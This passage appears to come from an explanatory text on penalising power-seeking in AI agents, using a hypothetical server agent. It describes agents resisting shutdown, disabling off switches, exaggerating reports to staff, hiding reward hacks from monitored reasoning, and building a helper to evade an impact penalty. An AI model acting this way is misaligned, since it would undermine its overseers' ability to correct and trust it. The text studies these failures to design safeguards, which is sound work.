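Turner tried to show that some simple reward functions favour power, so a designer could not avoid all such functions just by keeping the reward simple. If a short program computes a reward function under which the agent does not seek power, adding instructions that swap the values of some states produces a longer program that computes a reward function under which it does seek power.

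Suppose that each extra bit of program length halves a reward function's prior probability. If the instructions for the swap take k bits, then the reward functions that favour power are together at least 2⁻ᵏ times as probable as those that don't. Turner originally argued that k was bounded by a constant that did not depend on the environment, because one short program could try possible swaps until one worked.

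That search needs a description of the environment, and the length of the description counts towards k. Turner therefore withdrew the claim of a universal constant. The guarantee now weakens as the environment becomes more complex. The ratio is at least about one in a million when k is 20, but this lower bound falls to about one in 10³⁰¹ when k is 1,000, which is too small to be useful in practice.

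Turner still expects the true probability to be much higher than this bound. Many different swaps would work, and it seems unlikely that all of them are complicated. The bound also doesn't count reward functions that favour power and have short programs of their own, such as the server agent's 1 point per finished job. But Turner did not prove the stronger result, so a designer can't conclude from the theorem that most simple reward functions create an incentive to gain power, or rely on simplicity to avoid one.

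## Penalising routes to power one at a time

The theorems on power-seeking are about counts of reward functions, but a designer who relies on penalties has to penalise routes to power. Each penalty must be worded broadly enough to cover variants of the route without also covering ordinary work, and this is difficult even in the server agent's small world.

### Kinds of route

The table lists six broad ways the agent could gain or keep more control than its task requires. For each, it gives a penalty that covers too little and one that covers too much.

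| Kind of route | Narrow penalty, and what it misses | Broad penalty, and the work it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Buying a machine; misses renting one | Using more computing power than before; forbids running a large job |
| Permissions | Obtaining administrator rights; misses collecting many smaller rights | Any change in permissions; forbids renewing access that has expired |
| Continued operation | Cancelling a shutdown; misses having it postponed | Anything that makes a shutdown less likely; forbids working well |
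| Influence over people | Making false statements to staff; misses true but selective ones | Any message that changes a decision; forbids warning staff about a failing disk |
| Helpers or successors | Copying itself; misses setting up a different program with the same aim | Starting any program that runs unattended; forbids scheduling a nightly backup |
| The reward process | Editing the job counter; misses changing what the counter receives | Any effect on the count; forbids finishing jobs |

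The broad penalty on continued operation could also lead the agent to work badly on purpose, because staff are less likely to switch off an agent that does good work.

A designer can aim between the extremes, for example by penalising any increase in computing capacity that the staff have not approved. This covers buying, renting and borrowing, and still allows the large jobs that staff request. But the staff rely on the agent's reports to decide what to approve, so the agent could exaggerate the length of the queue until they agreed to another machine. To prevent that, the designer needs to penalise misleading reports too, and some cases are borderline, such as an accurate report that leaves out a quiet week.

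### How complete the list has to be

Some invented figures illustrate how small oversights add up. Suppose there are N routes and the designer overlooks each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one route stays open is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a designer has a 2% chance of overlooking each route, independently of the others, the chance of overlooking at least one is 18% for 10 routes and 87% for 100. To keep that chance to 5% with 100 routes, the designer would need to reduce the probability of overlooking each one to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

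In reality the oversights would be correlated. A designer who forgets that companies rent out machines will forget it for every rental company. Suppose the 100 routes fall into ten groups of ten, and the designer has a 2% chance of overlooking each group as a whole. The chance that at least one route is open is then 18% again, lower than if the oversights were independent. But the average number of open routes is 2 in both cases, so when the designer does overlook something, about 11 routes are open on average, compared with 2.3 when the oversights are independent, and the agent can find one more easily.

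The example also shows that N depends on how the designer counts routes. Renting from ten companies is one route if the penalty covers all renting, but ten if the designer has to name each company. The calculation therefore supports the general point that a long list needs very reliable entries, but it can't give the risk for a real system.

Closing one route can also open others. The war-game program Eurisko found that warships could also serve as fuel tenders, which stay behind the battle line, and then swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. According to Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One of Eurisko's new designs was a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid slowing the fleet.

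An open route does harm only if the agent finds it and gains by using it. Suppose the agent finds each open route with probability 10%, and half of those it finds are worth taking. With 100 independent routes, the chance that it takes at least one falls from 87% to about 10%. If a more capable agent finds each open route with probability 90%, the chance is 60%, even though the designer has penalised the same routes. In the text games that Roth and colleagues filled with planted loopholes, reading the file with the answer consistently helped models win. Exploiting bugs in the games' logic gave mixed results, partly because some models didn't see how to use a bug to win.

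### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an online article on AI alignment, explains why an agent is likely to find the gaps in a list of penalties. If a plan X scores best under the agent's reward, similar plans usually score well too. So after the designer penalises X, the new best plan may be the one most like X that the penalty doesn't cover.

Suppose the server agent gets 18 points if it buys a second machine, 17.5 if it rents one, 17 if it borrows one from another department, and 10 for steady work. A 10-point penalty on buying makes renting the best plan. A further penalty on renting makes borrowing the best, and the agent goes back to steady work only after a third penalty, on borrowing. If the engineers' test system had no rental service and no other departments, the first penalty would appear to have solved the problem.

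Arbital's main example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out their rubbish. When its programmers make it more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so they add a 100-point penalty for that. It then plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it plans to invent a new one. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After a penalty for persuading people to use drugs, the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish. Later, when it is capable enough to prevent changes to its goal, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

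The programmers in the story have two advantages. They notice each plan before the AI carries it out, and until the end the AI can't stop them from editing its goal. Even so, they get no warning of the final plan, because each penalty works well for the options the AI has at the time.

According to Arbital, the problem should recur when three conditions hold. First, the agent has to search for plans by their results, so that when one plan is blocked, it can find another that reaches the same goal. Second, the domain has to be so rich that nobody can be sure they have described every similar plan. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer who wants an agent to avoid the centre can check all nine squares. Third, the agent must lack an exact definition of what people value in that domain. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, even though people can't list every good move, because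 it has an exact definition of winning.

The server agent lacks an exact definition of what the company wants. Its owners determine how rich its domain is. If the agent can only start, pause and restart jobs on one isolated machine, a careful designer might manage to check everything. That is much less likely if the agent has internet access and a purchasing account.

Writers on AI safety call a problem *patch-resistant* if they expect simple fixes to move the difficulty elsewhere instead of removing it. This judgement reflects present knowledge and doesn't mean the problem is unsolvable. For example, someone might think that a goal covering everything people value would prevent most nearest unblocked strategies, but that nobody yet knows how to give an agent such a goal.

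Arbital compares the idea of a bad outcome to the word "poisonous", which is a simple idea to a person even though the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary. This is less of a problem for language models, which have learned many such ideas from text, as the effect of a two-word reminder not to cheat suggests. But it is still a problem for penalties that a program has to calculate from a list of events.

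### Would anyone build such an agent?

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning rewards from human judgements, accepted most of the article's argument in a comment but doubted that it described a real danger. He wrote that a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so reasonable people would work on other designs. He saw the problem as a reason not to build agents that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal. The article's author suspected that advanced agents, even those designed to do what an overseer would approve of, would still end up choosing the maximum of something over a rich set of options.

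Christiano's prediction was only partly right. Developers in 2026 do not usually write a crude goal and patch it until it is safe, but they do patch known exploits in rewards that come from tests or learned models. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes programming agents that copied existing solutions instead of writing code. Depending on the task, they recovered the solution from the project's version history, from files left over from building the software, or from a parallel copy of the source code. The developers removed all of these sources. The agents had found several routes to the same shortcut, although the developers did not block one route and then see an agent move to the next.

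*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar cleaning and a judge model that inspected code after it had passed the tests. Submissions that the judge classified as successful hacks earned no reward. A detected hack was therefore no worse for the agent than an honest failure, so an agent that couldn't solve a task lost nothing by trying a hack that the judge might miss.

Penalties can work well when designers know the exploit and can detect it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small language model had learned to exploit a loophole in a test environment. Researchers subtracted between 0.25 and 0.75 points each time they detected the exploit, and the true reward recovered and kept improving throughout training. They also tried two versions of a remedy that changed the model's instructions during training. One left the true reward at zero and the other at about 40%.

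*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows that designers need not know every exploit in advance. Its method detects unwanted patterns in a model's answers during training and adds or updates penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and produced better answers than the learned reward alone. Retraining the reward model on the discovered patterns did not prevent the hacking, and its accuracy on a test set only rose from 78.5% to 78.6%. The method can detect a pattern only after it has appeared in the model's answers. That is good enough for an overused phrase in a story, but if the server agent got control of the shutdown schedule, a penalty added afterwards might come too late.

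A longer test of patching gave worse results. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated how societies add constraints to close loopholes as language models find them, for instance in rules on drug patents and credit cards. In five environments, loopholes were still accumulating after 100 rounds. Many constraints addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so later outputs often used the same mechanism while appearing to comply with the new wording. Exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward function itself. But scores peaked early in most environments, and many later exploits scored poorly. Patching may therefore limit what an agent gains even if it never closes every loophole.

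### The MACHIAVELLI games

None of these patches penalised gaining power. To study such a penalty, researchers can use MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games that Pan, Chan and colleagues published in 2023. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Labels record each action's points, whether it is unethical and how much power it involves. The power score adds up four kinds of influence over a whole game: physical impact, money, effects on people's well-being, and social influence.

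Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents on ten of the games. Some learned only to earn points. Others also had an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicts whether an action is immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking. If Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, the conscience changes it during training to

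Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ × [1 if the predicted harm exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0]

where λ sets the weight of each type of bad behaviour. This is close to the method of subtracting a penalty for each listed event, except that a model recognises the events. Mujtaba and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the trained agent unchanged and mixes its preferences with a classifier's predictions when it plays.

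| Agent | Power (random agent = 100) | Points (% of those available) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 100 | 12.0 |
| Trained only on points | 163.7 | 29.7 |
| Trained on points with a penalty | 106.3 | 27.7 |
| Trained only on points, then mixed equally with a classifier | 96.4 | 15.6 |

Training for points raised power well above the random level. The penalty removed 90% of the increase and reduced points by only 7%, while the later correction removed all of the increase but reduced points by nearly half. Results varied widely between games. For the agents trained only on points, the money score averaged 151 with a standard deviation of 144.

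The result is good evidence that penalising a kind of power that people have labelled can make an agent seek less of it, without making the agent much worse at its task. It is weaker evidence about routes to power that nobody foresaw, because the games list every available action and an agent can't invent a new one. The penalty also targets the same broad categories that the researchers then measure.

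The games show some substitution between kinds of bad behaviour. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents by one label at a time, power-seeking, killing and physical harm tended to move together, while deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction. They suggest that the alternative in a scene is often a milder violation, such as deceiving someone instead of killing them. The artificial conscience penalised many kinds of behaviour at once and mostly avoided this problem. Deception fell from 142 to 98 and spying from 130 to 111, on a scale where a random agent scores 100.

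Mujtaba and colleagues trained the classifiers for their method on one set of games and used them to label actions in others. The classifiers missed some relevant choices and raised many false alarms. For money, they caught 89% of the relevant choices, but the published scores imply that only about 30% of their alarms were correct. For physical impact, they caught 85%, and only about 11% of the alarms were correct. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because these mostly make an agent more cautious. But false alarms would be expensive for a company if they stopped its server agent from restarting machines.

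### Penalties that depend on detection

If every purchase is penalised, a 10-point penalty deters the server agent from buying a second machine that would gain it 8 points. If a monitor detects only half of all purchases, the expected penalty falls to 5 points, and the agent gains 3 points on average by buying. To deter the agent, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection. The penalty must therefore be more than 16 points if the monitor detects half of all purchases, and more than 800 if it detects one in a hundred.

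With penalties this large, even rare false alarms can deter the agent from ordinary work. Suppose the penalty is just over 800 points and the monitor wrongly flags one ordinary job in 500. Each job earns 1 point but carries an expected penalty of about 1.6 points, so the agent does best by doing nothing.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses training in which an agent earns rewards for completing a mission and penalties when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking a safety rule still increases the agent's average reward after penalties, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle to get round. An agent that used inverse reward design would instead treat the rule as evidence of what its designers want. Baum adds that further training can improve an agent's ability to evade the monitor, which lowers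 the probability of detection and therefore the expected penalty. The argument shows what training would reward, but a real agent may not discover the violation that increases its reward.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, and so penalised the signs of a shortcut. The run did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

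During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the 61% drop.

Although the run did not measure power, it is relevant because many penalties on routes to power would rely on similar signs. If the server agent lost points whenever its reasoning mentioned obtaining another machine, training might teach it to obtain the machine without mentioning the plan, and the staff would lose an early warning. A penalty on having the machine would avoid this problem, provided someone could reliably check how many machines the agent controls.

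### Learning from patches

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that an agent could learn from its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designer forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and, after another patch, a red one. The robot could instead identify what the patches have in common and infer that it shouldn't break any vases, without needing a patch for every colour. The hope is that enough varied patches would let an agent infer quite different restrictions, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

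One commenter objected that designers would not write such foolish patches. A child whose grandfather shouts at them for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue vases is allowed. Armstrong meant the patches only as illustrations, but the objection shows that the agent would need a sense of how broadly a complaint applies.

Another commenter pointed out that learning tends to favour simple explanations. This helps with the vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". The same tendency does harm when the unwanted explanation is simpler, as it may be when people give rewards by pressing a button. "Get the button pressed" may explain the rewards more simply than any account of what the people want. Armstrong similarly worried that the agent might learn to manipulate people.

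The experiments give some support to both sides. The MACHIAVELLI classifiers caught most of the labelled behaviour in games they had not been trained on, so they had learned something more general than a list of examples. But retraining a reward model on discovered hacks did not stop a language model from hacking. For the server agent, patches against buying, renting and borrowing machines would probably suggest a rule against acquiring computing capacity, but they would give much less reason to infer a rule against persuading staff to postpone a shutdown.

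### Listing what is allowed

Arbital recommends that the agent choose only from categories of plans that people have actively approved, instead of from every conceivable plan minus some forbidden categories. For the server agent, the approved categories might include starting a queued job, restarting a crashed machine, installing an approved update and sending a purchase request.

Leaving something off a list of permitted actions is generally safer than leaving something off a list of penalties. If the designer forgets to penalise a route to power, the agent may take it, and the mistake may have no visible effect until a more capable agent exploits it. An agent that lacks permission for a useful action can't do that part of its work until someone adds the action to the list, and people usually notice the lost work. A company can also enforce a list of permitted actions outside the reward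 function, by withholding the permissions needed for anything else, so no gain in reward can outweigh the restriction.

Limiting a server agent to a list of approved actions makes it less useful, because it regularly meets faults that nobody anticipated. Staff who get tired of adding actions one at a time may approve something very general, such as running any program, which would bring back most of the routes to power that the list had excluded.

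Approving individual actions also doesn't mean approving every plan that combines them. An agent with 20 permitted actions has about ten trillion possible ten-action sequences, too many to review. The server agent needs to send purchase requests because machines fail, but a long series of reasonable requests could still leave it in control of ten machines. To penalise that, a designer would have to measure how much control the agent had gained, whichever permitted actions it had used.

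## Penalising power itself

An impact measure is a general formula for how much an agent changes the world or its own abilities. A designer who subtracts this measure from the reward doesn't have to list the ways of gaining control, because the formula should register all of them. The server agent would lose points for ending up with ten machines whether it had bought them, rented them or talked staff into handing them over. Researchers designed the first impact measures to stop agents from breaking things, and later adapted them to limit power.

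### Keeping other states within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured damage by what an agent can no longer reach. The reachability R(s; x) of state x from state s is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with each step it needs, and is 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the agent's state s with a baseline state s′ and averages the losses over all states x:

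penalty = average of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

An agent that wedges a box into a corner can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so it receives a larger penalty than an agent that pushes the box to a spot where it can still be moved.

The choice of baseline changed how agents behaved. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated restaurant took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When the baseline was the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted, an agent earned its reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back so that it broke after all. The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, removed both kinds of behaviour.

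Penalising an agent by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment can leave it with no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion, as Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in 2020. In their example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. Their method gives the agent extra reward for being able to complete randomly chosen future tasks, and counts only tasks that would still have been possible if it had done nothing from the start. Where they could calculate this reward exactly, the agent caused no side effects. With a neural-network approximation, it caused about one per episode in the hardest puzzle, compared with three for an agent without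 the extra reward.

These methods do little to limit power, because they penalise only the loss of options. Buying a second machine would take no options away from the server agent, so it would incur no penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty on gains as well as losses, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and need not resemble the true reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under auxiliary reward function i if it took action a now and pursued only that reward afterwards. Writing ∅ for doing nothing for one step, the agent's new reward is

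R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal, measured by the best return it could get. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight. POWER averages the same kind of return over many reward functions, so AUP comes close to penalising the agent for changes in its POWER.

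Suppose the server agent has one machine, γ is 0.9, and the designer supplies two auxiliary goals, indexing documents and converting videos. Each earns 1 point per machine per hour. A supplier offers more machines, for this hour only, and accepting takes the whole hour. If the agent does nothing, it can start on an auxiliary goal an hour later, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it accepts a second machine, the figure is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The total change over both goals is 18, the denominator is also 18, and the penalty is therefore λ. With λ set to 9:

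| Action this hour | Best return per auxiliary goal | Penalty | Return from jobs | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes a job | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Accepts a second machine | 18 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Accepts nine more machines | 90 | 81 | 90 | 9 |

A fixed 10-point penalty on buying machines failed when the agent could get ten at once. A penalty on power itself grows with the power gained, so the same λ deters the agent from acquiring any number of machines. It applies equally to machines the agent rents or borrows.

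The penalty also applies to useful work that increases the agent's abilities. Suppose the agent's only machine has crashed and λ is 9. The agent loses 1 point for restarting the machine but then earns 9 points from jobs, so it still restarts it. But Krakovna and colleagues warned in a 2018 paper that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses does.

Turner and colleagues penalised gains in ability as well as losses to deter agents from avoiding shutdown. If staff are about to switch an agent off, hiding from them leaves it with far more ability than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reuses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects, which is reasonable for protecting objects but would not penalise this kind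 of hiding.

A one-step comparison can also underestimate a gain. If the supplier's offer stays open, an agent pursuing an auxiliary goal could do nothing for an hour and accept afterwards. The return after doing nothing rises to 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so the measured change per goal falls from 9 to 1.8, and λ would have to exceed 72 to deter the agent from accepting one machine. The same problem arises with an off switch. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, at 1 point per step, disabling the switch now returns 1/(1 − γ) and disabling it one step later returns γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1, however long the agent would go on running. A comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250 at the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. They address this by having the agent predict further ahead and compare acting once and then waiting for several steps with waiting the whole time.

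### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. Across these, the agent had to get past a crate without wedging it in a corner, avoid bumping into a pacing person, leave an off switch alone, save a vase without putting it back in danger, and let a pallet through to the person waiting for it. They also tested versions of AUP with one part changed.

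| Method | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability, with a never-acted baseline | Off switch, vase |
| AUP with a starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP with a never-acted baseline | Vase |
| AUP that penalises only losses | Off switch |
| AUP without looking ahead | Off switch |
| Full AUP | None |

Five random auxiliary reward functions were enough. This supports the idea that abilities are correlated, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals often preserves its ability to pursue the right one.

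In the off-switch test, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. The version that didn't look ahead left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. With λ that high, it didn't reach the goal in any test, because doing so ended the episode and its ability to pursue every auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing was λ, which exceeded the reward of 1.

A year later, Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. They used a single auxiliary reward function, the output of a network that had learned to compress the screen into one number. They measured side effects as disturbance to green cells, which the main reward ignored. AUP reduced side effects to 28% of the level produced by the same learning algorithm without a penalty in the easiest building task, 39% in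 a task where new cells appeared at random, 63% in a harder building task, and about 75% in a task of removing cells. It earned about as much reward as the unpenalised algorithm, or more, in every task except the harder building task.

The results were sensitive to the settings. In the easiest task, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the average reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at a λ of 5 the agent stopped moving. With eight auxiliary reward functions instead of one, the reward fell to 0.2, which surprised the researchers because extra functions had helped in the grid worlds. SafeLife also has no people to overpower and no off switch. The off-switch test is the only one of these experiments that is directly relevant to power.

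### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language-model agents. They replaced the auxiliary returns with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be weaker models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The designer doesn't choose λ but sets a target rate α for violations, and after every action the system updates

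λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, which is how the rate settles at one in twenty. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate cannot exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the baseline action is always safe and the overseers' scores always distinguish it from the alternatives.

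In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches.

| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
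| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method hit its targets closely, but at the 5% target it lost most of the benefit of the stronger patches. It did better in *Pendragon Rising*, one of the MACHIAVELLI games, where a 10% target cut violations from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. In a grid world whose risks changed with the seasons, AUP with a fixed λ did more harm than the adjustable version in summer and wasted time in winter, once standing still for 33 steps.

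A gain in power affects the penalty only if it changes the overseers' scores. Someone also has to determine whether each action was a violation. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run rate. If the server agent took over the shutdown schedule, raising λ afterwards might have no effect.

### Repairing the measure

In 2020 Turner considered how well AUP would work on an agent clever enough to look for faults in the formula. He started with a single auxiliary reward, which gives the agent 1 point for every step it stays switched on. This is a good stand-in for power, because resources, allies and control over the staff all help an agent stay on. He found several problems and proposed a fix for each.

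A clever agent could become much better at its own task without raising its measured ability to survive. For example, it could build a device that restrains it whenever it starts to pursue survival for its own sake. The measure would then not rise, however much power the agent had for other purposes. Turner's fix was to use the agent's own reward as the auxiliary reward. An agent seeks power to earn more of its own reward, so it can't benefit from power that leaves its ability to earn that reward unchanged.

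This change penalised the agent for every point it earned, since earning a point now counted as an increase in its return. Turner therefore left the immediate reward out of the comparison and penalised only changes in what the agent could earn later. The researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe.

The denominator was another weakness. It grows with the agent's ability, so going from ten machines to eleven costs a tenth as much as going from one to two. Turner replaced it with the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Finally, he dropped the penalty on losses, because an agent that cares about its own reward has no need of one, and many cautious plans involve giving up some ability. If V is the best return available under the agent's own reward, the penalty became

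λ × max(V after acting − V after waiting, 0) / (V now − return from waiting one step)

Turner tried the new formula on the off-switch test without looking ahead. With the original formula, the agent had disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. With the repaired one, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. This is an improvement, but whether the agent accepts shutdown still depends on the designer's choice of λ. Turner suggested starting with a large λ and lowering it slowly until the agent does something useful.

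The server agent shows how that could go wrong. Suppose it can accept nine more machines, again for this hour only. V is 100 after accepting and 10 after waiting, a difference of 90, and the denominator is 90 − 9 = 81, so the penalty is about 1.11λ. Now suppose instead that its only machine has crashed. V is 10 after a restart and 9 after waiting, the denominator is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, and the penalty is again about 1.11λ. With the new denominator, the penalty no longer reflects the size of the gain. The agent will restart the machine only if λ is below 8.1, but it will accept the nine machines unless λ is above 72. A takeover that needed many separate actions would incur the penalty many times, so the formula works better against gradual gains than against a sudden one.

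Turner thought the choice of the "do nothing" action hardly mattered, as long as it didn't systematically help the agent. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that inaction is not always a safe policy. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so a robot driver would receive no penalty for spilling it. Similarly, if the servers fail whenever their agent stops maintaining them, the failure counts as normal under the measure.

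### A helper that hides the gain

Stuart Armstrong and a commenter named Ofer found a way round the repaired formula. The agent builds a second program with the same goal and arranges the work so that no step appears to increase the agent's own power.

Suppose the server agent can finish the helper by five o'clock and programs it to check the time when it starts. If the helper starts at five, it blocks the agent for an hour, does nothing else, and begins to gather machines at six. If the helper starts at six because the agent took an hour off, it begins to gather machines immediately. Since the gathering begins at six either way, carrying on and pausing for an hour lead to the same expected return at every stage of the work. The formula penalises only the difference between the two returns, so the penalty is zero.

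Once the helper is running, the agent can do nothing, which never incurs a penalty. The helper can gather any number of machines because the penalty isn't part of its goal. Armstrong argued more generally that the formula measures what the agent could do, so an agent that can restrict its own future actions can lower that measurement at any time.

Turner broadly agreed with the objection, though he had doubted that an agent would gain by building such a helper. The problem had survived all the repairs, which he considered some evidence that it was hard. He didn't think the evidence was strong, because critics had declared AUP doomed several times before over faults he had been able to repair. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), states that it presents no approach that "reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power".

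This sequence closely resembles patching a list of penalties. Someone finds a plan that the formula misses, the designer changes the formula, and the best remaining plan exploits the new version, much as the nearest unblocked strategy does with a list. Unlike a list, a formula has only a few parts that could be faulty, mainly the abilities it measures, the alternative it compares them with and the scale. Each repair also covers every supplier, permission and kind of machine at once, so a designer could plausibly fix all the faults. However, a gap in a list leaves the other penalties in force, whereas the helper makes the whole measure ineffective. To block the helper, the designer would have to count the power of any program the agent creates, and then of any person or company that acts for the agent, and these additions start to resemble a list again.

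### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

A narrower approach is to remove only the agent's reason to resist shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined this in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. The agent should accept shutdown without wanting to cause it. One way to do this, *utility indifference*, is to give the agent a reward on shutdown equal to what it would have expected to receive by carrying on.

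When staff planned to switch the server agent off after three hours, it could expect a return of 2.71 if it complied and 9 if it spent an hour cancelling the shutdown. Steady work from the moment of shutdown onwards would be worth 10 points at that moment. If the agent receives those 10 points when it is switched off, they are worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 at the start, and compliance returns 2.71 + 7.29 = 10. Cancelling would still return 9, one point less, so the agent no longer has a reason to do it.

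The reward for being shut down must be between about 8.6 and 10 points. If it is lower, the agent would do better to cancel the shutdown. If it is higher, the agent would do better to be switched off than to keep working, so it might crash a few servers to provoke the staff into switching it off. The reward must therefore change with the agent's own estimate of its prospects.

An indifferent agent also has no incentive to keep the switch working. It gains nothing by reconnecting a loose cable or giving its helpers a switch of their own. The compensating reward doesn't discourage other routes to power either. An agent with ten machines would expect ten times as much reward from continuing as an agent with one, so its compensation would be ten times as large, and it would have just as much reason to acquire more machines. Indifference could remove one reason to resist control, but the designer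 would need other methods to address the remaining problems.

### Rewarding human power

If the worry is that people will lose control, a designer could reward the agent for the control that people have. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed such a reward. Let V(g) be the probability that a person could bring about goal g if they wanted to, given their limited knowledge and the way others behave. The person's power, in bits, is

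W = log₂ ΣV(g)²

where the sum covers a wide range of possible goals. Someone who can choose reliably between two outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at 50% each, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The agent therefore has a reason to make people's choices reliable, and it never needs to work out what they actually want.

The agent's reward combines everyone's power in a way that favours equality. Each person contributes −1/X, where X is the sum inside the logarithm, and the reward rises with the total of these contributions. Two people with 1 bit of power each together contribute −½ − ½ = −1. If the agent takes away one person's last choice, that person's contribution falls to −1. The other person's contribution is always below zero, so no gain in their power can make up for the loss.

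In a small grid world, a robot with this reward learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could get through. It did so in all five training runs without knowing where the person wanted to go.

Heitzig and Potham also list some incentives that may be less desirable. They leave open whether these count as faults, since the robot would act on them only if that increased people's total power. The robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this made them better at reaching their goals. It would generally disable a button that destroys it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone, and if it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. This last incentive is a serious drawback for anyone who started from the problem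 of the off switch. Heitzig and Potham limit how strongly the robot maximises the reward, in case the formula misses something important about power, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

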